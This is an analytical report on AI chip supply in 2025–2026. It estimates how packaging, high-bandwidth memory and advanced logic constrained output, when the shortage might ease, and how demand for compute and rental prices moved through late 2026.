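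Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion worth of HBM in 2025, up from $8.4 billion in 2024, while the whole market grew from about $18 billion to $35 billion. The four designers' combined share of the market rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, and reached 97% in the last quarter. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all they could make that year. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years in the industry.

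US export controls also changed who bought HBM. Chinese companies stocked up before new restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December, worth about $1.4 billion. The controls then cut off most of these sales, which left more HBM for US chip designers just as their demand rose sharply.

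### How Epoch AI estimates these shares

Nobody publishes a count of how much HBM or packaging goes into AI chips. Epoch AI calculates it from the number of chips:

share of supply = (chips made × amount of the part per chip ÷ yield) ÷ global supply of the part

Yield is the fraction of chips that survive manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips mostly by dividing reported revenue by estimated prices. It then assigns each chip's parts to the earlier quarter when the factory probably used them. It also adds chips that companies made but hadn't sold, because these used up capacity too. The unsold chips include some 600,000–700,000 H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, which export rules blocked in April 2025, and about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock at the end of that year.

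Epoch AI estimates the supply of each part differently. For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between the year-end capacities in the table above. For HBM, it uses the manufacturers' sales. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometer process, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis had estimated 385,000.

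Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing prices, yields, capacities and delays from plausible ranges. It reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia and JP Morgan. Nvidia said it had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's revenue model gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. For the H100 and H200, Nvidia said 4 million and the model gave 4.3 million. On packaging, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan 96,000, perhaps because JP Morgan's figure includes other customers of Google's chip partner, Broadcom. Some other checks are weaker. For example, Epoch AI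 compares its Google and AMD shares with estimates from the website SemiWiki, which is also one of its sources for total capacity.

### Over 90% or 80–85%?

Epoch AI first estimated that the four designers took over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. In May 2026, it put the CoWoS share at roughly 80–85% after TSMC's expansion.

Most of the difference arises because the estimates cover different periods. The lower range covers only the last three quarters of 2025. With the first quarter's 99% included, the later estimate for the full year is about 87%. The first estimate covered packaging for chips that shipped in 2025, so its year began around November 2024, when TSMC had less capacity and almost none to spare.

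The first estimate divided by a capacity of 580,000–625,000 wafers, whereas the later figures imply about 645,000 for calendar 2025. The designers' 87% share of 645,000 is about 560,000 wafers, which would be 93% of the midpoint of the first estimate's range. Epoch AI also changed how it treated unfinished chips between the two versions, so the match with the first estimate isn't exact.

The logic estimate changed less, from about 12% to 10% in Epoch AI's later version. That version counts a wafer when TSMC finishes it, about 10 weeks before the accelerator ships, instead of assuming 16 weeks.

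### Does a high share mean a bottleneck?

Epoch AI infers from the difference between these shares that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025. This is probably right, but the shares alone are weaker evidence than they seem, especially for memory.

The 99% figure for CoWoS is a share of capacity, so it means that TSMC had almost none left. The 97% figure for HBM is a share of what manufacturers sold, which can't show by itself that HBM was scarce. If AI chips were the only use for HBM, AI companies would account for 100% of sales even if half of the production lines stood idle. The manufacturers' statements are better evidence of scarcity.

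A share can also rise much more than demand does. The four designers' share of HBM rose from about 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 85% in the next, but the dollar value of their use rose by only about 15%, from $4.8 billion to $5.6 billion. The rest of the increase in share came from the market shrinking by $1 billion as Chinese buyers dropped out. If anything, that made HBM easier for US companies to get for a while.

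A lower share doesn't prove that there was spare capacity, either. The 14–17% of CoWoS that the four designers didn't use from April 2025 includes capacity for other customers, idle lines and errors in the estimate. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026. The share is also an average across all types of CoWoS, so it can hide a shortage of the type that Nvidia's newest chips need.

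The case that logic was easier to get rests mainly on price. Epoch AI notes that factories were using most of their advanced logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, but that AI companies could outbid makers of phones and PCs for it. Nvidia could probably have afforded to pay much more, since doubling the price of the logic in a B200 would have added $900 to the cost of making each chip, and Epoch AI puts the chip's selling price at about $37,000. A company that paid more for packaging mostly just got it ahead of other AI chip companies, since AI chips were already using nearly all of it.

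According to Epoch AI's FAQ for the same data, all three inputs have been in tight supply since 2023. For logic, that is hard to reconcile with mid-2023, when order books were half empty and Nvidia had wafers in storage. The claim fits 2025 better, and logic is likely to become a more serious limit as new AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

### From packaging wafers to megawatts

The table shows how much computing a month of packaging capacity provides. It traces 1,000 CoWoS wafers through to a datacenter, once with H100s and once with B300s.

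| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages per wafer | 25 | 15 |
| Packages that work | 97% | 90% |
| Accelerators from 1,000 wafers | 24,250 | 13,500 |
| H100e per accelerator | 1 | 2.53 |
| Compute | 24,000 H100e | 34,000 H100e |
| Rated power per accelerator | 700 W | 1,400 W |
| Datacenter power | 34 MW | 38 MW |

Epoch AI estimates that a CoWoS-L wafer costs $17,000 and that packaging a B200 costs $1,100, which implies about 15 packages per wafer. The B300 should be similar, since it is an upgrade of the B200. An H100 package has about 60% as much silicon as a B200 package, so about 25 should fit on a wafer.

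Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of CoWoS-S packages work, and a lower share of CoWoS-L packages. The 90% used here for CoWoS-L is a rough guess. The B200's production costs imply about 83%, but yields improved during 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a datacenter draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, because of servers, networking and cooling, so the last row doubles the chips' rated power. For the B300 that gives about 1,110 watts per H100e, close to the roughly 1,160 watts of facility power per H100e at Abilene, which has a mix of B200s and B300s.

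A wafer of B300s provides about 40% more compute than a wafer of H100s, even though it holds far fewer chips. Better chips therefore let manufacturers produce more compute with the same scarce packaging capacity.

Nvidia used about 59% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. It could package about 550,000 B300s a month with the same share of 70,000 wafers a month, the middle of the range for capacity at the end of 2025. Each month's chips would provide 1.4 million H100 equivalents and need about 1.5 gigawatts of datacenter power, more than the whole Abilene campus.

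Actual sales were lower. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 888,000 Blackwell chips in the third quarter of 2025, or just under 300,000 a month. TSMC had about a quarter less packaging capacity when it made those chips, and Nvidia was still using some of its share of that capacity for Hopper chips.

The same arithmetic shows why memory replaced packaging as the limit. The B200's costs imply that HBM cost about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, if TSMC had used all 70,000 wafers a month for B300s, the packages would have needed about $13.6 billion of HBM per quarter. The entire HBM market was about $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so memory would have run out before packaging capacity did.

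A year earlier, filling all 37,500 wafers a month with H100s would have taken about $3.4 billion of HBM per quarter, or $5.9 billion with H200s at the same price. The HBM market was then about $7.5 billion. Chinese companies were buying a good part of that, so memory wasn't plentiful, but it wasn't clearly the tighter limit.

### Production grew fast anyway

Deliveries can keep growing during a shortage. The H100 was sold out in 2023, yet Nvidia's quarterly sales of it rose from about 57,000 in the first quarter to 422,000 in the last, according to Epoch AI.

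Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity across all the major chip designers grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. This is the growth rate of compute sold each quarter rather than of the installed stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions of compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 took off, and had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.3-fold figure averages over both periods, so it is a poor guide to the pace at the end of 2025.

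In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold at more than 15 million H100e, but its data for Nvidia and Google covered only the start of the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which includes the full quarter, gives roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. It also estimates that the stock tripled that year, so chipmakers delivered about twice as much compute in 2025 as in all previous years combined.

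More packaging and better chips seem to explain most of this growth. Nvidia's use of CoWoS wafers doubled from 187,000 in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025. If each wafer also provided 40% more compute, as in the comparison of the H100 and B300, Nvidia's output of compute would have grown 2.8-fold. Epoch AI estimates that new compute from all designers grew 2.7-fold. The close match is partly luck, because Nvidia made several other chips in both years.

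Some of the compute that companies had bought by the end of 2025 was not yet running, because servers take time to install. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation if the average delay between sale and use was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two quarters.

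## Has the chip shortage eased in 2026, and when might it?

AI chip output grew very quickly in 2026, but there is little sign that the overall shortage had eased by the end of the year. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity, and its third-quarter revenue was 41% higher than a year earlier. Even so, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between demand and supply was still large. Wei couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept asking for more while TSMC expanded, according to a Chinese report on the company's earnings call (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Packaging will probably catch up with demand first, perhaps in 2027, and memory last, in 2028 or later.

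### Growing output and a closing gap

People often run two claims together: that chipmakers are producing more, and that they are catching up with demand. The size of the shortage depends on both amounts:

gap = 1 − (output ÷ demand)

If output and demand both double, the gap stays the same.

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, earlier forecast that TSMC would reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. It said a shortage that year was relatively unlikely, partly because US export restrictions would cut sales to China. TSMC's capacity is now close to 130,000 wafers a month, almost 50% above the forecast, but packaging is still scarce because demand has exceeded DIGITIMES's expectations by even more.

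Demand is also hard to measure. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed what each customer told him, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, two cloud companies that hope to win the same client may both order chips to serve it. A gap between supply and demand calculated from customers' requests may well be too large. TSMC therefore judges for itself how much to build. It also checks the progress of AI datacenters, down to the racks, so that its chips won't end up in storage.

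### Packaging is nearest to balance

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | |
| End of 2026 | about 130,000 | 86% |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 54% |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 30% |

The figures for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report. The 2027 figure is market chatter reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). All of these figures are rough, but together they indicate that capacity is growing fast and that the growth rate will fall.

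The best-known estimate is that the gap between supply and demand for TSMC's CoWoS chip packaging would narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026. techsoda (2026), in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, credits this estimate to the market research firm TrendForce, but TrendForce's original article, *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), attributes it to unnamed institutional investors cited in a Taiwanese newspaper. The article appeared in June and gave 20% as the current gap, so the investors expected it to halve in about six months. TrendForce's own analysts were more cautious. In *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), they expected the severe shortage to start easing slightly by 2027.

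The investors' estimate depends on growth in demand slowing. For the gap to fall from 20% to 10%, output has to rise from 80% to 90% of demand, a 12.5% increase relative to demand. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily through 2026, it was about 100,000 wafers a month in June and grew 30% in the second half. Demand could then have grown only about 16% in those six months. If demand also grew 30%, the gap would still be 20%. Nvidia's use of CoWoS wafers doubled from 2024 to 2025, or about 41% every six months. New lines at outside packaging firms, which the investors put at 50,000–60,000 wafers a month, would let demand grow faster, but its growth would still have to slow for the gap to close.

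TSMC's own statements about packaging are mixed. On July 16, Wei said that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Wei welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel, because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. Less than four weeks later, Jun He, the head of TSMC's packaging business, said, "We haven't fully met demand yet, but we're getting very close". Both statements can be true, since even a small shortage delays some customers, but Jun He was presenting his own division's progress.

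The evidence from the autumn is closer to Wei's version. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described packaging as still in short supply in September. In October, Tom's Hardware published *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, and TSMC would be unlikely to raise prices that much if it expected to have spare capacity soon.

Packaging can still catch up sooner than the other parts. As TrendForce notes, it doesn't need the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that advanced logic depends on, so expanding it costs less. Packaging tools take seven to nine months or more to arrive, so orders from October 2026 can add capacity around the middle of 2027. Yields have also improved. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) puts the yield of TSMC's newest large packages above 98%. At that rate, the same number of wafers produces about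 9% more working packages than at 90%, a plausible yield for Blackwell.

More CoWoS capacity may only move the bottleneck. He expected the next few years to bring memory shortages and tight supplies of the base layers that connect packages to circuit boards.

### Logic has become scarcer

In 2023, TSMC had spare capacity for the logic in AI chips. By 2026 it no longer did, mainly because AI chips had moved to the 3-nanometer process that high-end phones and PCs were already using. According to TrendForce, most phone and PC processors had not yet moved on to 2 nanometers, so they competed with AI chips for the same production lines. Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC at 3 nanometers. Most designers also finalize a chip one to three years before production, which makes it hard to switch manufacturers in a shortage.

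TSMC's 3-nanometer output is growing too. The process brought in 30% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 33% in the third, while the company's total revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, revenue from 3-nanometer wafers grew by about 28%, though part of that may be due to higher prices.

But TSMC has said all year that demand exceeds supply. In the January earnings call, management called TSMC's wafers the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of power, according to StatementDog's Chinese summary, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. According to Mujtaba's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*, Wei expected shortages to last into 2027 and beyond. In June, Wei called the year's growth "insane" and said restrictions were "everywhere", according to Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026). Wei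 still expected the industry to find a balance eventually, because suppliers wouldn't want to suffer for a third year in a row.

New factories won't help much before late 2027. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of TSMC's October call, reports that the company's second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. Another 3-nanometer factory, in Tainan, Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028. Until then, TSMC is converting machines from its 5-nanometer lines and getting more wafers out of its existing factories. It also expects to double its annual output of 2-nanometer chips in 2027, which should free some 3-nanometer capacity as phone makers switch to the newer chips.

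Broadcom, Google's chip partner, still needed more TSMC wafers in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). Broadcom also named optical components and circuit boards as constraints. The article gives an unattributed forecast that wafer and packaging supply will stay tight through 2027 and 2028. Those dates fit TSMC's construction schedule.

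The shortage has also spread to less advanced chips. Chen (2026), in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*, found that factories using older processes were raising their prices in July and that some chip designers had orders they couldn't fill.

### Memory is the tightest

Memory makers' profits are the clearest sign of how scarce memory has become. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 80%. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7%. TSMC's Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin.

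Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix thinks the shortage could persist through 2030. The company has already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix has an interest in this forecast, because customers who fear a long shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices. But the customers who signed these agreements also have their own information about demand.

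Investors are less sure, and SK Hynix shares have fallen by just over half from their mid-2026 peak because of worries that AI spending will slow. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, says SK Hynix's new site at Yongin could add to supply from 2028. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also warns of overcapacity later.

Memory has swung between shortage and glut before. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described the latest cycle in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new factories. AI models needed much more memory when they began to handle longer texts, but prices took about a year to rise, and the companies took another three to six months to start building. A memory factory takes two years to build, so few new ones will open before late 2027 or 2028.

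The delay makes it easy to build too much. Suppose three equal companies supply 100 units of memory and customers want 120. If each company builds enough to fill the whole gap of 20 by itself, supply reaches 160 two years later. If demand grows 15% a year, it reaches 159 and the market is balanced. If it grows only 5% a year, it reaches 132, and about a sixth of the capacity has no buyers. The companies have already paid for their factories, so they keep producing as long as the price covers their running costs. Prices then collapse and the companies stop building, which leads to the next shortage.

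HBM could make a glut worse. A wafer yields only a third to a quarter as many bits of HBM as of DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built. If AI companies cut their HBM orders, manufacturers could use the same wafers to make three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM canceled. Long-term agreements reduce this risk for manufacturers if customers honor them in a downturn.

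SK Hynix and the people who predict a glut would both expect memory to stay scarce in 2027. They mostly agree about when new factories will open but disagree about demand after that, and neither can know how much memory AI companies will want in 2029.

Techsoda argues instead that certification now limits the supply of HBM more than capacity does, because memory makers need Nvidia's approval before they can supply memory for its newest chips. Nvidia certified three suppliers in June 2026, but early estimates gave SK Hynix 60–70% of the orders. Certification affects which company gets the business, but a lack of memory better explains an 80% profit margin, since prices for ordinary DRAM, which needs no such approval, had also tripled by March.

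### What sets the pace of new supply

Memory and logic factories both need cleanrooms, where filters keep the air almost free of dust. Patel called cleanrooms the biggest bottleneck for 2026 and 2027, because companies have nowhere to put new machines. He estimated that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built datacenters in as little as eight months. Memory makers have looked for ways to avoid this wait, and Micron bought an existing factory from a Taiwanese company that made older types of chips.

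Suppliers also hesitate to build as much as their customers ask for, which is reasonable for companies that have lived through several gluts. Patel says Nvidia plans for a little less than an AI company needs, and each company further up the supply chain plans for less again, in some cases half, so the shortfall grows along the chain.

SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in 2026, less than half of its operating profit for the third quarter alone, and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. Much of that payout comes from a one-time investment gain, and a new cleanroom takes more than a year to build however much the company spends. Still, SK Hynix could afford to build more capacity for 2028 and 2029.

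TSMC has become bolder about expanding. In July it raised its investment plan for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, and UBS expects $90 billion.

Customers can speed up factory construction by taking on some of the risk. According to Patel, a chip designer can promise not to cancel or return an order, and may also pay a deposit. If demand then falls, the customer loses money on chips it doesn't need, but the manufacturer has still sold part of its new factory's output.

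### Will lithography machines be the limit by 2030?

Patel argued that ASML's EUV machines will be the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He estimated that a gigawatt of datacenter capacity filled with Rubin, Nvidia's new chip for late 2026, needs about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Each 3-nanometer wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which comes to 1.1 million passes. Patel put the total for all the wafers at about 2 million.

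One machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000

A gigawatt of chips per year therefore needs about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounded to 3.5. He estimated that chipmakers already had 250–300 machines and that ASML would deliver 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if used for nothing else.

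The arithmetic is correct, but the ceiling matters only if the industry reaches it. Chipmakers delivered about 13 million H100e in 2025, which need roughly 16 GW at 1,200 watts each. If new compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and compute per watt improves 1.34-fold a year, the power needed for new chips will grow almost 1.9-fold a year. The table compares this with Patel's machines.

| Year | EUV machines at year-end | Limit if AI uses them all | Limit if AI uses half | New AI chips at recent growth |
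|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 345 | 100 GW | 50 GW | 30 GW |
| 2027 | 425 | 120 GW | 60 GW | 55 GW |
| 2028 | 510 | 145 GW | 75 GW | 105 GW |
| 2029 | 605 | 175 GW | 85 GW | 195 GW |
| 2030 | 705 | 200 GW | 100 GW | 360 GW |

At recent growth rates, AI chips would reach the limit in 2028 if half of the machines were available for them, and in 2029 if all the machines were. These dates match Patel's. Growth would then slow but continue, because the number of machines would still rise by about 17% a year and chips would keep improving.

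The limit could be higher for two reasons. Patel left out improvements in the machines for simplicity, although he said that their capabilities had more than doubled over time. If each machine processed 50% more wafers by 2030, the limit would be 300 GW. Since the interview, ASML has also announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028, according to an analyst on TSMC's July call.

The economics also favor expansion. By Patel's figures, 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of datacenter capacity they make possible costs around $50 billion. Chipmakers could pay several times as much for each machine without adding much to the cost of a datacenter. But Patel says the specialists who make the machines' mirrors and light sources can't be trained quickly, even with more money, and that ASML's suppliers don't yet believe they need to expand so much.

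Dwarkesh Patel suggested making AI chips on older 7-nanometer lines, which can work without EUV. Dylan Patel agreed that companies might do this if compute became valuable enough, but thought it would be a poor substitute. A model would have to run on more of these weaker chips, which would spend more time and power exchanging data.

TSMC's statements about equipment have been inconsistent. Wei said in June that advanced chipmaking equipment was in short supply, but the finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans. On balance, EUV machines will probably limit chip supply at the end of the decade if demand keeps growing at its recent pace, but they don't explain the shortage in 2026.

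### Who gets the scarce chips

Manufacturers couldn't fill every order in 2026, so they had to choose among their customers, which mostly helped Nvidia. Chen and Chen, in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, reported that Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's main packaging capacity for two years. Dwarkesh Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have over 70% of 3-nanometer wafer capacity by 2027.

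Patel's explanation is that Nvidia committed earlier than Google or Amazon, with orders it couldn't cancel. When demand for Google's own AI products jumped in late 2025 and Google asked for more, TSMC said 2026 was sold out and offered perhaps 5–10% extra. Google therefore had to fill some of its datacenters with Nvidia GPUs, even though its own TPUs would have suited it better. TrendForce also found that Google was short of materials because it had been slow to secure components. The two accounts agree on the outcome, but Patel called his a narrative he had put together from supply-chain data.

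Factors other than size also affect who gets capacity. Patel said TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors because it expects their business to be steadier than the AI chip business. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity will rise in 2027 and Nvidia's will fall, as AI agents increase demand for processors. Amazon has also gained 3-nanometer capacity for its AI chips.

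Anthropic benefited from moving early. According to Patel, it negotiated a deal for a million of Google's TPUs before Google's leaders realized how much they would want the chips for Google's own models.

Companies that can commit tens of billions of dollars years in advance can plan large datacenters with some confidence that the chips will arrive. A smaller company that can't predict its demand for 2028 has to take what is left, usually at a higher price. But Nvidia also sells to many small cloud companies, which Dwarkesh Patel thinks is a deliberate way to avoid depending on a few giant customers. The shortage therefore favors large chip designers more clearly than it favors large datacenter operators.

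### How far the premise holds

Datacenters could grow in number and size even if the shortage continues, as long as chipmakers deliver more chips each year, as they did in 2026, and companies have powered buildings ready for them.

If packaging catches up in 2027 but memory doesn't until 2028, finished chips will stay scarce until 2028, and some of TSMC's new packaging lines may have to wait for HBM.

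An end to the shortage would not necessarily help datacenter construction. If new factories ended it, builders would get more chips at lower prices. But it could also end because AI companies cut their orders, as the investors who sold SK Hynix shares fear. In that case, chips would be easy to buy because fewer companies were building datacenters.

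## How fast is demand for compute growing, and can buyers keep paying for it?

Demand for AI compute was still growing very fast in late 2026, but spending on datacenters was growing faster than the cash that pays for it. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning 3.5 times as much as at the start of the year. Five of the largest builders doubled their capital spending and, for the first time since at least 2011, spent more than their operations brought in. Rents for Nvidia's chips fell sharply in November, which suggests some customers had more compute than they wanted. The largest companies can probably keep paying through 2027 by borrowing and selling shares. After that, they will need AI revenue to keep growing quickly.

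### What the compute is for

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The world's stock of AI compute has grown more slowly, roughly tripling in 2025.

A single training run still takes up very little of that stock. The 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 could repeat the training of Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's summary, in three and a half hours at their peak rate, or about 0.04% of a year. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, the run's share of the stock's yearly capacity doubles each year but takes eight years to reach 10%. Growth in final training runs is therefore a better guide to how large one site or cluster has to be than to how many chips the world needs.

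AI labs use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and they rarely publish how they divide it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users (inference). Final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of the $5 billion. Inference's share has probably grown since then because paid use has grown so much. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate training from inference.

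Revenue is the best public measure of paid use. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026. It suggests that coding agents may explain the jump, because they became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

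An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, sometimes for hours. A model that writes a 1,000-word answer in 10 seconds would write 2,880 times as much text in eight hours. Real agents spend part of their time waiting for other programs, but they also reread their earlier work, which takes more compute.

The results of cloud companies, which sell compute, show the same growth. The table gives year-on-year changes for the third quarter of 2026. The last row comes from NVIDIA, whose quarter ended on October 25, and the other rows come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

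| Measure | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Text processed on Amazon's Bedrock service, in tokens | nearly 17-fold |
| Google Cloud revenue | 103% |
| Microsoft Azure revenue | 48% |
| Amazon Web Services revenue | 39% |
| Nvidia datacenter revenue | 110% |

The cloud figures include a lot of non-AI computing, and part of Google's growth came from selling TPU systems to other companies. Nvidia's figure is closer to what buyers spent on AI chips. If a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year, as Bengio's 2024 report found, Nvidia's customers received about 2.7 times as much new compute as a year earlier. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate that the amount of new compute has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

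Epoch AI found that the leading laboratories use a minority of this compute. Among the other buyers, Meta gets most of its return on AI from better-targeted advertising. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years, the laboratories' share may be so large that their compute can't grow much faster than total production. Their demand would then affect the chip supply much more directly.

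### Rents, waiting customers and order backlogs

Rental prices are a better guide to unmet demand than sales are, and they can change daily. Most of the prices below come from Ornn, a platform for trading GPU time.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Price or change |
|---|---|---|
| May 30 | B200, per hour | $6.11, then a record |
| September 7 | B200, per hour | $6.75 |
| September 7 | H100, per hour | $3.28, up 22% in a month |
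| October 1 | Four Nvidia GPU models at the cloud company Nebius | up 17–21% |
| November 8–24 | B200, on demand | down 8.8% |
| November | Multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips | down 30–40% within weeks |

Rental prices mostly rose until October. In June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that the B200's rental price would pass its May record, according to TechNews 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By September, the price was 10% above that record.

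The rise in H100 rental prices was more surprising, since the chip came out in 2022. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) explains that companies turned to older chips when they couldn't get enough newer ones. A B200 has well over twice the peak compute of an H100 but cost only 2.06 times as much to rent, so the H100 was more expensive per unit of peak compute. Nebius raised its prices three weeks later. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) describes that increase as a sign of a deepening shortage.

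Measures of H100 rental prices vary widely. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions put the price at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Comparing one index in September with another in October could therefore show a 20% rise or fall even if prices had not changed.

Companies also ration compute without changing its price. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on its subscriptions, partly because some customers were running its coding agent around the clock. Such limits are weaker evidence of a shortage than rising chip rental prices, because a company that charges a flat monthly fee has a reason to limit heavy users even when it has spare chips.

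Microsoft's backlog of contracted commercial revenue was $677 billion at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier. Supply fairly clearly held the company back that quarter. It spent about $45 billion on capital projects and leases instead of the planned $50 billion, because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late.

A cloud company's backlog becomes revenue only if its customers can pay. When an AI company promises to buy $100 billion of cloud services, it records the promise as a commitment, and the cloud company records the same $100 billion as backlog. A large backlog therefore adds little to the evidence that demand is real if a few AI companies account for much of it.

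### What happened in November

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers. A Chinese summary of that report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), gives the contract prices shown in the last row of the table. It also quotes Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, who had just rented B200s and B300s for three to five years at prices 20% below October's average.

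财联社 gives several causes: a new US export order left more chips in the American market, financing became more expensive, and delays in datacenter construction reduced demand for Nvidia's chips. The order best explains a sudden drop because it could add supply within weeks, though that would be a one-time addition.

Construction delays explain the unsold servers but not the falling rents. When delays stop companies from installing more chips, the chips already running in datacenters should rent for more. The falling rents mean that either new supply reached customers or customers wanted less compute.

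There is some evidence that buyers wanted less compute. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* (The Information) reports that brokers have noticed AI startups quietly trying to rent out servers. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic handed back chips. But Anthropic had blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its losses, so it may only have been switching to cheaper capacity.

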